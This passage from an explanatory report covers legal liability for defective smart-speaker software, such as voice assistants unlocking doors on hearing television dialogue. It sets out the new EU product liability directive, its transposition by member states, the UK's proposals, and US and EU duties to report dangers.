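A kitchen speaker needs the internet for most commands, so an update should reach nearly every one in use. A speaker that has spent a year in a cupboard will still have old software when it is plugged back in, but the company can have its servers refuse unlock commands from it until it has updated.

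### Europe's new liability rules

A new European Union law, Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, makes it easier to sue over software like this. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers damage must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

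The directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A speech recogniser that runs in a data centre is therefore a product, as is the smart speaker that uses it. The directive excludes free and open-source software not supplied commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product may still be liable.

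Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, which can include some misuse, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. A television playing in the same room as a smart speaker is clearly foreseeable. Courts must also consider the product's effects in combination with other products, such as a speaker used with a lock, and whether it continues to learn after sale.

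Under the EU's old product liability rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. For a smart speaker, that could be its whole working life. If a 2029 update makes a speaker unlock doors during films, the company can't defend itself by showing that the speaker was safe when it went on sale in 2027.

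A manufacturer can still argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't use the defence just because it didn't look. It would struggle to use it for failures caused by television dialogue, since researchers published methods for finding them in 2020. The defence might work better for a fault that arises only from an unforeseeable combination of later products.

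The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss on its own. The Portland recording and an unwanted dollhouse would therefore probably not give anyone a claim, but a smoke alarm that fails to sound in a fire clearly could.

Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep records, but deleting recordings protects people's privacy. A sensible compromise is to keep software versions, test results, counts of dangerous actions and the reasons for each decision to continue or halt a release, since these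 usually matter more in court than recordings of strangers' conversations.

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (3 November 2026) found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 states had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The article describes the deadline as two months away, so its count may be a few weeks older than its publication date. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson.

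A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a court in a state without a new law would have to start from the old one. The old rules also continue to apply to products already on the market. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will operate side by side for about ten years. Two identical speakers that run the same update and make the same mistake could fall under different rules because one reached the market a month earlier.

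The United Kingdom has not made a comparable change yet. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, and it plans to publish a final report in late 2027.

### Reporting a danger before anyone sues

Liability law applies after someone has suffered damage, but other laws require companies to report dangers to the authorities earlier. In the United States, a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury has to inform the CPSC within 24 hours, even if nobody has been injured. If it isn't sure whether the information is serious enough to report, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate. Once a recall is in place, nobody may sell the unrepaired product.

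The EU has its own rule requiring dangerous consumer products to be reported. A newer rule, in force since 11 September 2026, sets a 24-hour reporting deadline, but The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) describes it as covering security vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. A film that accidentally opens doors is not an attack, and it is probably not a security incident in that sense either.

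In the US, an unwanted order or a leaked conversation would not normally trigger the duty to report to the CPSC, because it injures nobody. A front door unlocked by mistake is a less clear case, because a stranger could walk in and hurt someone. If this happens in one of the first 10,000 homes, the company has to decide within days, from that single case, whether it has a defect to report, as well as halting the release and looking for the cause.
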